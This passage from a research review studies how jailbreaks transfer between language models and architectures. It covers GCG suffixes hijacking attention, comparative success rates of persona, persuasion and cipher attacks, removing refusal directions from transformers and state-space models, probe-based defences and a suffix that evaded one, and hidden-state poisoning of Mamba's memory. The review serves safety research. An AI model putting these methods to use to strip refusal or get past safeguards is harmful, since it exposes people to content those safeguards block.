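Transfer was more likely when the request's alignment was low and when the push and the sideways shift were large. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix built for one would work on the other. Some suffixes failed on the request they were built for but worked on others. Because the sideways shift mattered, successful suffixes seem to do more than weaken refusal.

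Suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen2.5 than the reverse. Ball and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as the better aligned model, and an attacker may need a more powerful suffix to get past its training. But Qwen2.5 is also easier to jailbreak with suffixes built on it, so the difference may arise mainly because Qwen2.5 is a weak target.

*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, 2025) attributes the limited transfer of optimised sequences, such as suffixes, to overfitting, meaning that they exploit details of the source model's parameters that other models don't share. The explanation is similar for image jailbreaks that rely on fine detail peculiar to one model.

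### Do suffixes depend on attention?

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) traced how a suffix affects the answer. They built 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma 2 2B and combined them with 741 harmful requests, making nearly 900,000 prompts. They call a suffix more universal if it works on more requests to a single model, whether or not it transfers to other models. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

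In these prompts, the request comes first, then the suffix, then a few marker tokens that signal the start of the model's answer. The researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked later parts of the sequence, one at a time, from attending to the suffix. When they blocked the markers, the jailbreak almost always failed. In most cases it still failed when they also started the answer with words of agreement, so the suffix must do more than produce a compliant opening.

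They then paired successful and failed attacks on the same request. Copying the attention output at the markers from the successful attack into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed.

To measure a suffix's influence, they calculated its share of the attention output at the last marker. A share is the dot product of one contribution with the total output, divided by the total's squared length. For example, if the suffix contributes the vector (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0), so the suffix's share is 12/16, or 75%, and the request's is 4/16, or 25%. GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the influence of other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks. In some layers, they supplied nearly all of the attention output, while the request supplied almost none. More universal suffixes dominated the output more. Suppressing this effect at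 least halved the attack's success and did little harm to the model's ordinary performance.

These results don't establish that suffixes are a transformer-specific attack. Attention is the only component that moves information between tokens in a transformer, so a suffix has to influence the answer through it. The results are informative because they show that this influence passes mainly through the markers and is unusually strong there. In a state-space model, a suffix might have the same effect by dominating the fixed-size memory when the model reaches the markers. In a hybrid, it could work through either attention or the fixed-size memory. Ben-Tov and colleagues checked their main results on Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are also transformers.

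Most suffixes also fail on other transformers, so testing a few on a Mamba model would require the same control as testing internal perturbations. Researchers can also build new suffixes on the Mamba model itself, as the later section on internal interventions discusses.

### Twenty models and 33 jailbreak strategies

Suffixes are only one kind of jailbreak. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 33 jailbreak strategies in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, which later appeared at the ICLR conference as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. They applied each strategy to 313 harmful requests and sent each of the resulting 10,329 prompts ten times to each of 20 open models. Seven of the models are from the Llama 3 series, seven from Gemma and six from Qwen2.5, and they range from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The StrongREJECT judge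 scored the answers, about two million in total, from 0 to 1 for being both harmful and useful.

Most prompts got similar scores across all ten answers, but nearly one in five got both the lowest and the highest possible score. A study that collects only one answer per prompt could easily misclassify these prompts. Angell and colleagues define a prompt's strength on the source model as its average score over the ten answers. They count a prompt as a success on the target model if its best score there is at least 0.5.

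To measure how similar two models are, they take 10,000 harmless prompts and, in each model, find the 100 other prompts whose representations are nearest to each one. The similarity is the number of prompt-and-neighbour pairs that appear in both models, divided by the number that appear in at least one.

For example, take four prompts, about soup, bread, sorting a list and repairing a loop, and find one nearest neighbour for each:

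| Prompt | Nearest in model 1 | Nearest in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | Bread | Bread |
| Bread | Soup | Soup |
| Sorting | Loop | Loop |
| Loop | Sorting | Bread |

The models agree on three of the five distinct pairs, so their similarity is 0.6. In the real experiment, two models that chose neighbours at random would score about 0.005.

Like centred kernel alignment, this measure is unaffected by rotations, so a high score is consistent with Gupta and colleagues' finding that perturbations of representations mostly fail to transfer.

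A jailbreak's strength on the source model and the similarity of the two models both predicted whether it would work on the target. To test these predictors together, Angell and colleagues measured how well strength on the source ranks prompts by success on the target. Their score is the probability that a random prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a random prompt that fails. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For each pair of models, they averaged the scores from both directions, with each model serving once as the source.

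Pairs of very similar models always had high scores, but some dissimilar pairs did too, so the overall relationship between similarity and score was loose, as Angell (2026) said in a talk on the work. The relationship was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. However, only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives 15 pairs, and three of the six are 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The tighter relationship may therefore be due in large part to models coming from the same family.

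The ranking score also doesn't measure how often attacks transfer. If only ten of the 10,329 prompts succeed on the target, and they are the ten strongest on the source, the score is a perfect 1 even though the target resists nearly all of the prompts. The experiment shows that similar models tend to be vulnerable to the same prompts, which is useful to an attacker choosing a source model but doesn't mean that either model is easy to jailbreak.

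Every model in the study was a text-only transformer that generates from left to right. Angell and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest studying vision-language models and mixtures of experts in future work. Papers in this field often say a jailbreak transfers "across architectures" when they mean across model families, such as from Llama to Qwen. By the definition used here, those families have nearly the same architecture.

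### Making two models more alike

A correlation between similarity and transfer could have some other cause, so Angell and colleagues also changed the similarity of three pairs of models. They used distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B on answers from Qwen2.5 7B, and Qwen2.5 14B on answers from Gemma 2 27B.

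The researchers trained each student on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, plus 5,120 refusals of harmful requests that the student had generated before training. According to Angell, this kind of training destroys a model's tendency to refuse if the refusals are left out. The researchers never asked the teacher a harmful question during distillation.

The largest rise in similarity was between Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2.5 14B, from 0.28 to 0.42. On average, the two models went from sharing about 44 of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbours to sharing about 59. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Most of the change came early in training. Distillation between two Llama models barely changed their similarity.

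Transfer from student to teacher then improved in two tests. In one, the researchers used the same 10,329 prompts and kept those that were strong on the student. These were now more likely to succeed on the teacher. Since neither the full set of prompts nor the teacher had changed, the improvement came entirely from a change in which prompts were strong on the student. The improvement was fairly small, especially in the smaller models.

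In the other test, the researchers built new suffixes on each student before and after distillation. The suffixes built after distillation worked better on the teacher for all three pairs. The gain was slight for the smallest pair and much larger for the other two.

The experiment supports a causal link more strongly than the correlation does, but it doesn't isolate representations as the cause, because distillation also changes how the student writes and which instructions it handles well. Training each student for just as long on answers from an unrelated third model would help show whether the gain depends on resembling this particular teacher.

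### Which kinds of jailbreak transfer most

In the final version of their study, Angell and colleagues report that persona-style jailbreaks transferred far more often than ciphers, which disguise the request in a code. They argue that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of individual models.

Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured transfer for 13 attacks. They built prompts on DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, then tried them on Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The table gives the attack success rate on the targets, averaged over the combinations, with no baseline subtracted. The ratio compares that rate with the success rate on the source.

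| Attack | What it exploits | Average success on targets | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | Tendency to continue from an opening | 43.4% | 0.46 |
| PAP | Persuasion | 35.8% | 0.90 |
| ReNeLLM | Willingness to do a harmless-looking task | 32.3% | 0.43 |
| ActorBreaker | Gradual steering over several turns | 30.6% | 0.62 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Strategies found by another language model | 30.0% | 0.65 |
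| PAIR | Rewording by another language model | 28.4% | 1.34 |
| Flip | Reordered text | 22.9% | 1.32 |
| Multijail | Gaps in multilingual safety training | 19.2% | 0.95 |
| CodeAttacker | Requests in the form of code | 18.0% | 0.42 |
| DrAttack | Requests broken into parts | 11.4% | 2.62 |
| GPTFuzzer | Variations on existing jailbreaks | 7.8% | 0.31 |
| BON | Many small random changes to the text | 4.1% | 0.42 |
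| CipherChat | Ciphers | 3.7% | 0.14 |

Even the best attack succeeded only about 43% of the time on average. The most successful attacks mostly use ordinary language or a model's tendency to continue text, which any model that generates language probably shares.

The rate for ciphers may instead be low because the target models failed to decode the requests, as Maple and colleagues suggested for the encoding attacks in their benchmark. Two of the three targets have eight billion parameters or fewer, and ciphers could transfer better between more capable models.

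An attack's average ratio can also be high because the attack almost never works on one of the sources. DrAttack has by far the highest ratio, at 2.62, yet it succeeded on only 11.4% of attempts on the targets. When Xu and colleagues ran it directly against the sources, it succeeded on 2.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 49.5% of requests to DeepSeek V3. If prompts from both sources transferred at 11.4%, the ratio would be 4.6 for Claude and 0.2 for DeepSeek. Xu and colleagues interpret ratios above 1 as a sign that the source had stronger safety training than the target, which agrees with the asymmetry that Ball and colleagues found between Llama and Qwen.

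One of the sources, DeepSeek V3, is a mixture-of-experts model, and all three targets are dense transformers. But the averages combine DeepSeek with the other sources, so they don't show how well its prompts transferred. The attacks that Xu and colleagues ran directly on ten models are better evidence about architecture. LLM-Adaptive succeeded on 91% to 99% of requests against six of the models and on 5% or less against the other four. The six included DeepSeek V3, at 99%, and dense transformers such as Llama 3 8B. The success rate against Qwen2.5-Max, another mixture-of-experts model, was 0%. Safety training or a filter in the commercial service is a more likely reason for that difference than the mixture-of-experts design.

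### Shared representations, safety training or ancestry

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks transfer because models have similar representations, not merely because safety training is flawed. Their distillation experiment supports this explanation, since student models became better sources of transferable attacks after training on harmless answers.

Similar representations of harmless prompts can't be enough for jailbreaks to transfer, though. At Angell's talk, an audience member pointed out that a Llama model would represent such prompts in almost the same way before and after refusal training, yet respond very differently to harmful ones. Angell agreed that someone could construct such a counterexample. Vicuna v1.5 and Llama 2 may be a real one, since they respond so differently to the same suffixes. All 20 models in Angell's study had safety training, so the study included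 no pair in which only one model had been trained to refuse.

Shared safety-training data is a plausible rival explanation, since models that learned to refuse from similar examples should have similar gaps in what they refuse. The distillation experiment seems to count against this because the students never saw a refusal from their teachers, but a model's harmless answers may still pass on some effects of its safety training. Before distillation, one well-known persona jailbreak scored nearly 0.9 on average against Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen became much more resistant after training on harmless answers from Llama 3.1 8B, which resists that jailbreak. If resistance can spread through harmless answers, weaknesses in safety training might too. Angell presented the Qwen result as a single striking example and said that the evidence could not yet separate the possible mechanisms.

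Ancestry is even harder to separate from the other explanations. As Angell noted, models in the same family often train on the same data or are distilled from one another, which would make both their representations and their refusals similar. Models from different companies can also share ancestry. Vicuna's developers trained it on users' conversations with ChatGPT, which may explain why the 2023 suffixes transferred especially well to GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. But GPT-3.5 was also easy to jailbreak by other means. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the 13 attacks succeeded against it on an average of 59% of requests.

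The balance may differ between attacks. Ball (2026) extracted a vector from a model's activations on one class of jailbreaks and used it to make unrelated classes less effective. Effective jailbreaks also reduced the model's perception of harm, which suggests that many of them exploit a common mechanism. Angell, by contrast, suspects that persona jailbreaks work differently from suffixes. If so, persona jailbreaks might transfer because models process stories and roles in similar ways, while suffixes might transfer only when the models' refusal mechanisms have similar flaws.

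None of these explanations depends on the attention mechanism, so each could also explain transfer between a transformer and a state-space model. Angell and colleagues' similarity measure works for models with different tokenizers and vector lengths, so researchers could add Mamba models and hybrids to the same experiment. They could then check whether attacks transfer less between models with different architectures than between transformers that are equally similar and have comparable safety training.

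## Interventions on internals: is refusal the same thing in every architecture?

Prompt experiments can show that two models are vulnerable to the same attack, but not that they refuse in the same way internally. Researchers with white-box access can test this more directly by changing a model's activations and checking whether it still refuses. Most of this work has used transformers. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) extended it to three architectures that rely partly or entirely on mechanisms other than attention.

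### The refusal direction in transformers

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a refusal direction in the residual streams of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They calculated candidates at different layers and token positions, using the subtraction that Ball and colleagues later used, then kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts.

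If the refusal direction lies along the first of two coordinates, removing it changes a representation of (5, 1) to (0, 1). The 13 models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and removing the direction made them comply with many of these. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga. A small change to the weights can make the removal permanent.

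The result also depends on the system prompt. After this change to its weights, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, the rates were 79.2% and 74.8%. Anyone who can edit a model's weights can also leave out its system prompt, so the 79.9% figure for Llama better reflects the risk.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports several geometrically distinct refusal directions rather than a single one, but steering a model along any of them had much the same effect.

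Removing refusal also works unevenly on newer models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compares an older and a newer release in each of five pairs. After direction-based removal, the newer release refused between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more than the older one. Only the OLMo pair, both transformers, showed an increase clearly larger than the variation between runs. Refusal did not clearly increase from Qwen2.5 32B, a dense transformer, to Qwen3.8 27B, a hybrid, but this is weak evidence about architecture because the two models also differ in training and size.

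### Early tests on recurrent models

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three methods developed for transformers on Mamba and RWKV. Both architectures use a fixed-size memory instead of attention, but they update it by different rules.

Two of the methods transferred well. One reads a model's provisional next-token prediction from its intermediate layers, and the other uses probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba to give wrong answers whenever a certain name appeared in the prompt, and probes trained on prompts without that name could still identify the right answer when it was present.

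The third method, adding a steering vector to the activations, had weaker effects. The researchers tested it with multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including refusal. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and 0.2 in a transformer of similar size and training data. Steering had little or no effect on refusal at this size. At seven billion parameters, steering affected refusal less in RWKV than in Llama 2.

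The recurrent models may have had little refusal to steer, because Paulo and colleagues had fine-tuned them on a general chat dataset, whereas Llama 2 had extensive safety training. Their result therefore doesn't show that recurrent models refuse by different means. Bosco and Srinivasan had the same problem with Codestral-Mamba, a coding model that rarely refuses. A probe on its activations separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but no amount of steering made the model refuse while still writing coherent text.

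Other steering research on these designs has had different aims. For example, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) amplified selected activations in seven state-space models to improve their benchmark scores (*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*).

### Fitting a rotation between two models

Bosco and Srinivasan asked whether a refusal direction from one of two transformers, Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B, would also control refusal in a different kind of model. Their targets were Falcon-Mamba 7B, a pure state-space model; RWKV-6 7B; and Zamba2 7B, a hybrid that is mostly Mamba layers with some attention.

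To compare two models, they gave both the same harmful and harmless prompts and recorded the activations. Let X hold the source model's vectors, one column per prompt, and let Y hold the target's vectors in the same order. The best rotation is the matrix R that minimises

‖RX − Y‖, subject to RᵀR = I.

The condition on R ensures that R preserves all lengths and angles, but it allows reflections as well as rotations. If the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ is UΣVᵀ, then the solution is R = UVᵀ.

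For example, suppose model A represents two prompts as (3, 0) and (0, 1), and model B represents them as (0, 3) and (−1, 0). A quarter turn anticlockwise maps A's points exactly onto B's. If the same turn works for other prompts, a third prompt at (2, 2) in A will be at (−2, 2) in B, which a researcher can check. The turn also maps a refusal direction of (1, 0) in A to (0, 1) in B.

If B instead represented the first two prompts as (0, 3) and (0, 1), no rotation would fit, because the two vectors are at right angles in A and parallel in B. A flexible linear map could still fit them perfectly by collapsing the two dimensions into one. A good fit with a rotation is therefore stronger evidence that the two models arrange information in the same way. In Bosco and Srinivasan's tests, a flexible map sometimes mapped even a random direction to one that partly matched the target's refusal direction,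 with a cosine similarity of up to 0.515.

Their map isn't a pure rotation either, because before fitting it they rescaled every coordinate in both models to a common average and spread, which stretches some coordinates relative to others. Without rescaling, the mapped refusal directions from Llama and Mistral had cosine similarities of only 0.68 and 0.35 to Falcon-Mamba's own. Removing these directions barely changed how often Falcon-Mamba refused. With rescaling, the similarity was 0.998.

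### Moving a harm probe between architectures

The researchers first used the rotation to move a probe that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. As a control, they fitted the rotation on mismatched data, pairing the source model's vector for one prompt with the target model's vector for another.

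| Target of the Llama probe | Correct pairs | Mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| RWKV-6 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Zamba2 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The control shows that an arbitrary rotation would not have made the probe transfer. The probe also detected more than wording. On prompts matched for length and sentence structure, a classifier that saw only surface features scored 0.54, while the Llama probe still scored 1.00 in Falcon-Mamba.

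Perfect scores could hide differences between the models, so Bosco and Srinivasan made the test harder by leaving one harm category out of the training data at a time. On the hardest category, discrimination, Falcon-Mamba's own probe scored 0.78 and the transported one scored 0.75. Across the eight categories, the two probes' scores correlated at 0.99.

They argue that this close match rules out a map that merely found the target's own harm direction. But such a map would produce a probe almost identical to the target's own, so the two would do well and badly on the same categories. A rotation can also turn any single direction into any other. The paired prompts included both harmful and harmless ones, so the fit may align the two models' harm directions simply because harm is a major difference between the prompts in both models. Shuffling prompts separately within the harmful and harmless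 groups would be a more demanding control, because it would preserve this broad contrast.

The experiment does show that one architecture's harm direction can be found from another's using only prompts given to both models. That could help a defender who has few labelled examples for a new model. Bosco and Srinivasan used the same 4 to 64 labelled prompts either to fit a map from Llama to Falcon-Mamba or to estimate a direction in Falcon-Mamba directly. On a category of harm missing from the labels, the direction mapped from Llama scored 0.03 to 0.05 higher in AUROC than the direct estimate. With 64 labels and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 74.2% of harmful prompts, compared with 62.8% for the direct estimate. The advantage disappeared for kinds of harm that the labels covered.

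### Removing the transported direction

Detecting harm and controlling refusal are different, so the researchers also mapped the refusal direction into each target model and removed it there. They then sent plain harmful requests and measured the attack success rate. As a control, they mapped a random direction the same way, subtracted any component along the target's refusal direction, and removed the remaining direction from the model. This measures how much refusal a model loses when an arbitrary direction is removed.

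| Target and place of removal | Source | No change | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, block output | Llama | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba, block output | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6, time-mix output | Llama | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba output | Llama | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | Llama | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

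The result is clearest for Falcon-Mamba. Removing Llama's refusal direction raised the success rate by 33.5 percentage points, and the answers remained coherent. Removing a random direction made no difference. Removing Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction gave a similar success rate of 41.5%, as expected, because the two refusal directions were almost identical after the rotation.

In RWKV-6, removing a random direction also led to many answers that the judge rated as harmful. The gap between the refusal direction and the random one is still larger than sampling error would explain, but the judge seems to have exaggerated the effect of the random one. After the intervention, RWKV-6 often apologised and then either complied or repeated itself. Two people labelled a sample of the answers without knowing which direction had been removed. They rated 60.7% of 28 answers as harmful when it was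 the refusal direction, but only 5.9% of 17 when it was the random one. These samples are small, but they suggest that the true effect is larger than the table shows.

Intervening on Zamba2's Mamba layers had the largest effect in the study. The result for its attention layers is not decisive, because the 95% confidence intervals for the refusal direction (11.9% to 22.8%) and the random direction (5.5% to 14.0%) overlap. Only 13 of Zamba2's 81 layers have attention, and they share two sets of weights. Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that most of the information about refusal builds up in the Mamba layers because there are so many more of them, but they didn't test this.

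When the researchers intervened more strongly on Zamba2's Mamba layers, even the random direction produced a success rate of 85%, because the text broke down and the scoring counted it as compliance. They therefore chose a strength at which at least 80% of the answers remained coherent.

The evidence is weaker for transfer the other way, from Falcon-Mamba to the transformers. With a flexible map, removing Falcon-Mamba's refusal direction from Llama raised the success rate from 2.5% to 79.0%, compared with 8.0% for a random direction. In Mistral, the rate rose from 26.5% to 60.0%, compared with 27.0% for a random direction. With the rotation, the rate in Mistral was 92.5%, but only 3% of those answers were coherent, so the researchers don't count it as evidence. The RWKV-6 and Zamba2 7B tests also each used a single model, and no second release was available to repeat either test.

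### Where to estimate the direction

Bosco and Srinivasan found that where a researcher can cleanly estimate the refusal direction depends on the architecture. They recommend estimating it from a component's output, which contains only what that component adds, rather than from the residual stream, which mixes the contributions of all earlier layers. The output used can be that of attention in a transformer, and it is that of the Mamba block in Falcon-Mamba. RWKV-6 has two suitable places in each layer.

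To test this, they attacked two models with prefix injection, which exploits a model's tendency to continue from an opening, and then added the refusal direction to make the models refuse. They kept the strength constant but varied where they estimated the direction and where they added it. Without this defence, the attack succeeded about 98% of the time on both models.

| Direction estimated from | Direction added to | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral |
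|---|---|---|---|
| Component output | Component output | 6% | 15% |
| Component output | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

Changing where the direction was added made no statistically clear difference, but estimating it from the residual stream made the defence much worse. The 100% for Falcon-Mamba mostly reflects broken text that the judge counted as compliance. The first two Falcon-Mamba results are the same because each block adds only one output to the residual stream, so adding a vector just before or just after that step has the same effect. Comparing where the direction is added is therefore more informative for Mistral.

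The finding seems to conflict with Arditi and colleagues, who estimated their directions from the residual stream and could control refusal in all 13 transformers. Part of the explanation is how strongly the direction is applied. In further tests, Bosco and Srinivasan found that adding a small amount of a residual-stream direction could reduce attacks. On Llama, attack success fell from 27.5% to 7.5% with fully coherent answers, but the text became incoherent at slightly higher strengths. Arditi and colleagues also chose the best of many candidate directions. The Llama direction that worked in RWKV-6 and Zamba2 came from Llama's residual stream, so residual-stream directions can work, although they are harder to use.

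RWKV-6 is the exception. Adding its residual-stream direction had no effect on the attack, even at four times the size of the activations themselves.

On Mistral, a direction estimated from the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, reduced attack success from 100% to 0%. The best place to estimate such a direction therefore isn't necessarily where a model moves information between tokens, which is further reason to think that controlling refusal doesn't depend on attention.

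Falcon-Mamba also has a step size, which determines how strongly each token updates the memory and has no counterpart in a transformer. A probe could detect harm from the step size with an AUROC of 0.95. But when the researchers fixed the step size at a constant value, the refusal rate on 24 requests hardly changed, going from 91.7% to 95.8%. The model therefore doesn't seem to need the information about harm in the step size to refuse.

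### Strengthening refusal as a defence

The same direction can serve as a defence. Bosco and Srinivasan used a probe to check each prompt for harm and, if it detected any, added the model's own refusal direction throughout the answer. They tested this against prefix injection on four types of model.

| Model | Design | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | State-space | 98.0% | 5.0% |
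| Mistral | Transformer | 98.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama | Transformer | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| RWKV-6 | Recurrent | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Zamba2, attention output | Hybrid | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Zamba2, Mamba output | Hybrid | 31.7% | 5.0% |

The improvement on RWKV-6 is uncertain because the test had only 40 prompts and the confidence intervals overlap. At Zamba2's Mamba output, the probe flagged every harmless prompt placed inside a jailbreak template, so it wouldn't be usable in practice.

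The defence was much weaker against roleplay. On Falcon-Mamba, it reduced the success rate of roleplay attacks from 81.5% to 30.0%, but on Mistral it raised the rate from 63.5% to 78.0%. On RWKV-6, the probe detected every plain harmful request but none of the same requests inside a roleplay.

Many of Falcon-Mamba's answers began with a disclaimer, then returned to the role and complied. Also suppressing a separate direction associated with the role cut the jailbreak's success rate to 17.5%, but didn't solve the problem on RWKV-6 or Zamba2. The need for a second direction supports Angell's suspicion that persona jailbreaks work differently from suffix jailbreaks.

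Much of the difference between architectures in one of the roleplay results comes from where the researchers measured each group of models. The role direction pointed partly against refusal in Falcon-Mamba and RWKV-6, with cosine similarities of −0.30 and −0.49. In the residual streams of Llama and Mistral, it pointed the same way as refusal, at 0.65 and 0.74. At those transformers' attention outputs, however, the similarity was close to zero.

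Bosco and Srinivasan also compared their defence with a plain rule that returns a fixed refusal whenever the same probe fires. Both stopped every attack in that test. On a set of harmless prompts designed to look harmful, the model refused 32.5% with no defence, 46.3% with the added direction and 47.5% with the plain rule. They conclude that adding the direction gives no extra protection.

The plain rule of returning a fixed refusal is probably better in practice, because it doesn't depend on the length of the answer. The main tests allowed only 64 tokens per answer. At 256 tokens, prefix injection succeeded on Falcon-Mamba 17.5% of the time despite the defence, and only 10.5% of the answers were coherent. No tested strength of the defence both stopped the attack and kept the text readable.

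### Suffix search on a model without attention

Ben-Tov and colleagues found that a jailbreak suffix influences a transformer's answer through attention. Bosco and Srinivasan ran the gradient-based search GCG on Falcon-Mamba to see whether it also works on a model without attention. The suffixes succeeded on 22% of 100 requests, or 15% according to a second judge. With the same search settings, the rate was 41% on Mistral (16% according to the second judge), 6.7% on Qwen2.5 7B and 0% on Llama 3.1 8B. Falcon-Mamba's rate is therefore within the range of the three transformers.

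Part of the 22% may not be due to the suffixes, since Falcon-Mamba complied with 10.5% of plain harmful requests in the removal experiment. But another search, which didn't use gradients, found a suffix that succeeded 97.5% of the time, so automated suffix search doesn't require attention. Since the researchers built these suffixes on Falcon-Mamba itself, the results don't show whether a suffix built on a transformer would transfer to it. Unlike suffix search, the memory attacks in the next section depend on a component that dense transformers lack.

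The defence reduced GCG's success on Falcon-Mamba from 22% to 6%. When the search took the defence into account, the probe still fired on all 100 attacked prompts and only 1% succeeded. The same kind of attack weakened the probe on Mistral. However, a suffix aimed directly at an earlier version of Falcon-Mamba's probe evaded it every time and raised attack success from 6.7% to 95.0%. Giving more weight to the most harmful-looking tokens fixed this, because harmless-looking text at the end could no longer pull down the average.

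### Why copying fails and alignment works

These results fit Gupta and colleagues' theory that internal perturbations transfer only if the two models' representations line up. In Bosco and Srinivasan's tests, the refusal directions of the source and target models had a cosine similarity of about 0.01 before alignment. The theory predicts about the same value for unrelated directions in models of this size, so copying the direction unchanged should do almost nothing. Removing the direction worked after rescaling and rotation.

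The method of removing a refusal direction is therefore not specific to transformers, but a vector found in one model works on another only after someone has aligned the two models' activations. Alignment requires activations from both models on the same prompts, and removing the direction requires control over the target's internals. An attacker with only black-box access to a commercial service can't do either.

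An attacker with white-box access to a model has little need to transfer an attack from another model. Bosco and Srinivasan still see some added risk for open-weight state-space and hybrid models, because existing tools for removing refusal mostly target transformers and their work shows where to intervene in the other designs.

Work on transformers partly answers the objection that the rotation might depend on fitting it to harmful and harmless prompts. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained maps between seven transformers from three families, using about 1,000 general instruction-following conversations. Each map combines several layers of one model to predict each layer of the other. Across 42 pairings, the maps transferred refusal-suppressing vectors more effectively than earlier alignment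 methods. But these maps are more flexible than rotations, so they are weaker evidence that the models share the same geometry. Each pair of models also needs its own map.

Cristofano (2026), in *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs*, instead described refusal in one model as a mixture of concepts and rebuilt the mixture from another model's representations of those concepts. The refusal rate fell to 1% in one target model, GLM-4.6V. Applying either method to pairs made up of a transformer and a state-space model would help show whether the two designs share more than a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

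## State-space and hybrid models: attacks on a fixed-size memory

Mamba and transformers may refuse in similar ways internally, but they store earlier text differently. A transformer keeps separate vectors for every earlier token, and the model can use attention to read any of them later. A pure state-space model has only its fixed-size memory, so it can't go back to a token once the memory has lost it. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) describes an attack on this weakness called hidden-state poisoning, in which a short piece of text, the trigger, makes the memory discard much of what came before it.

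### How the memory loses information

Let xₜ be the vector for token t and hₜ the memory after the model has read it. Mamba updates the memory as follows:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ.

Aₜ determines how much of the old memory is kept, and Bₜ determines how much of the new token goes in. Both depend on the token through the step size Δₜ. Aₜ = exp(ΔₜA), where Δₜ is positive and A is a diagonal matrix of negative numbers that the model learns in training. Each update therefore multiplies every number in the old memory by a factor between 0 and 1. Where the entry of A is −1, a step size of 0.1 keeps about 90% of the old value and a step size of 1.2 keeps about 30%.

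The losses compound. If 30% of the old memory survives each new token, 9% remains after two tokens and about 0.07% (0.3⁶) after six. Whatever the new tokens have added will far outweigh that remnant.

Le Mercier and colleagues turn this into a condition on the length of the trigger. Suppose that every token in the trigger keeps at most a share ρ of the old memory, and that the last token adds a contribution of size m. After L tokens, the old memory has shrunk to at most ρᴸ‖h‖, which is smaller than m when

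L > log(‖h‖/m) / (−log ρ).

If the old memory is 100 times as large as m, four tokens are enough when ρ is 0.3, but it takes about 4,600 when ρ is 0.999. Since every token shrinks the memory at least slightly, ordinary text also satisfies the condition eventually. The proof therefore doesn't establish that a trained model has short triggers, which would have to be tested experimentally.

In one such experiment, a simple search found six-token triggers that left the memory in Mamba's first block almost the same whether or not other text came before them. With the best trigger, the memory states with and without earlier text had a cosine similarity of 0.997. However, Mamba-2.8b has 64 blocks, each with its own memory, and most triggers that Le Mercier and colleagues optimised against the first block harmed the model's answers less than ordinary sentences did.

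### The retrieval benchmark

To measure forgetting, the researchers built a benchmark called RoBench-25 from 120 abstracts of machine-learning papers, each with one true and one false statement to judge. The model reads a target abstract, then a trigger, then six unrelated abstracts, and finally the statements about the target. The score is twice the amount by which accuracy exceeds the 50% expected from guessing, so it ranges from 0 to 1, and accuracy below 50% also scores 0.

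The main comparison is between Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size trained on the same data. Neither was trained to follow instructions. The other models include SmolLM3-3B, a stronger transformer, and two hybrids, Jamba-1.7-Mini and Nemotron-3-Nano. The table gives their scores with seven triggers written in plain language.

| Model | Design | No trigger | Average with a trigger | Lowest with a trigger |
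|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | State-space | 0.242 | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Mamba-2-2.7b* | State-space | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.058 |
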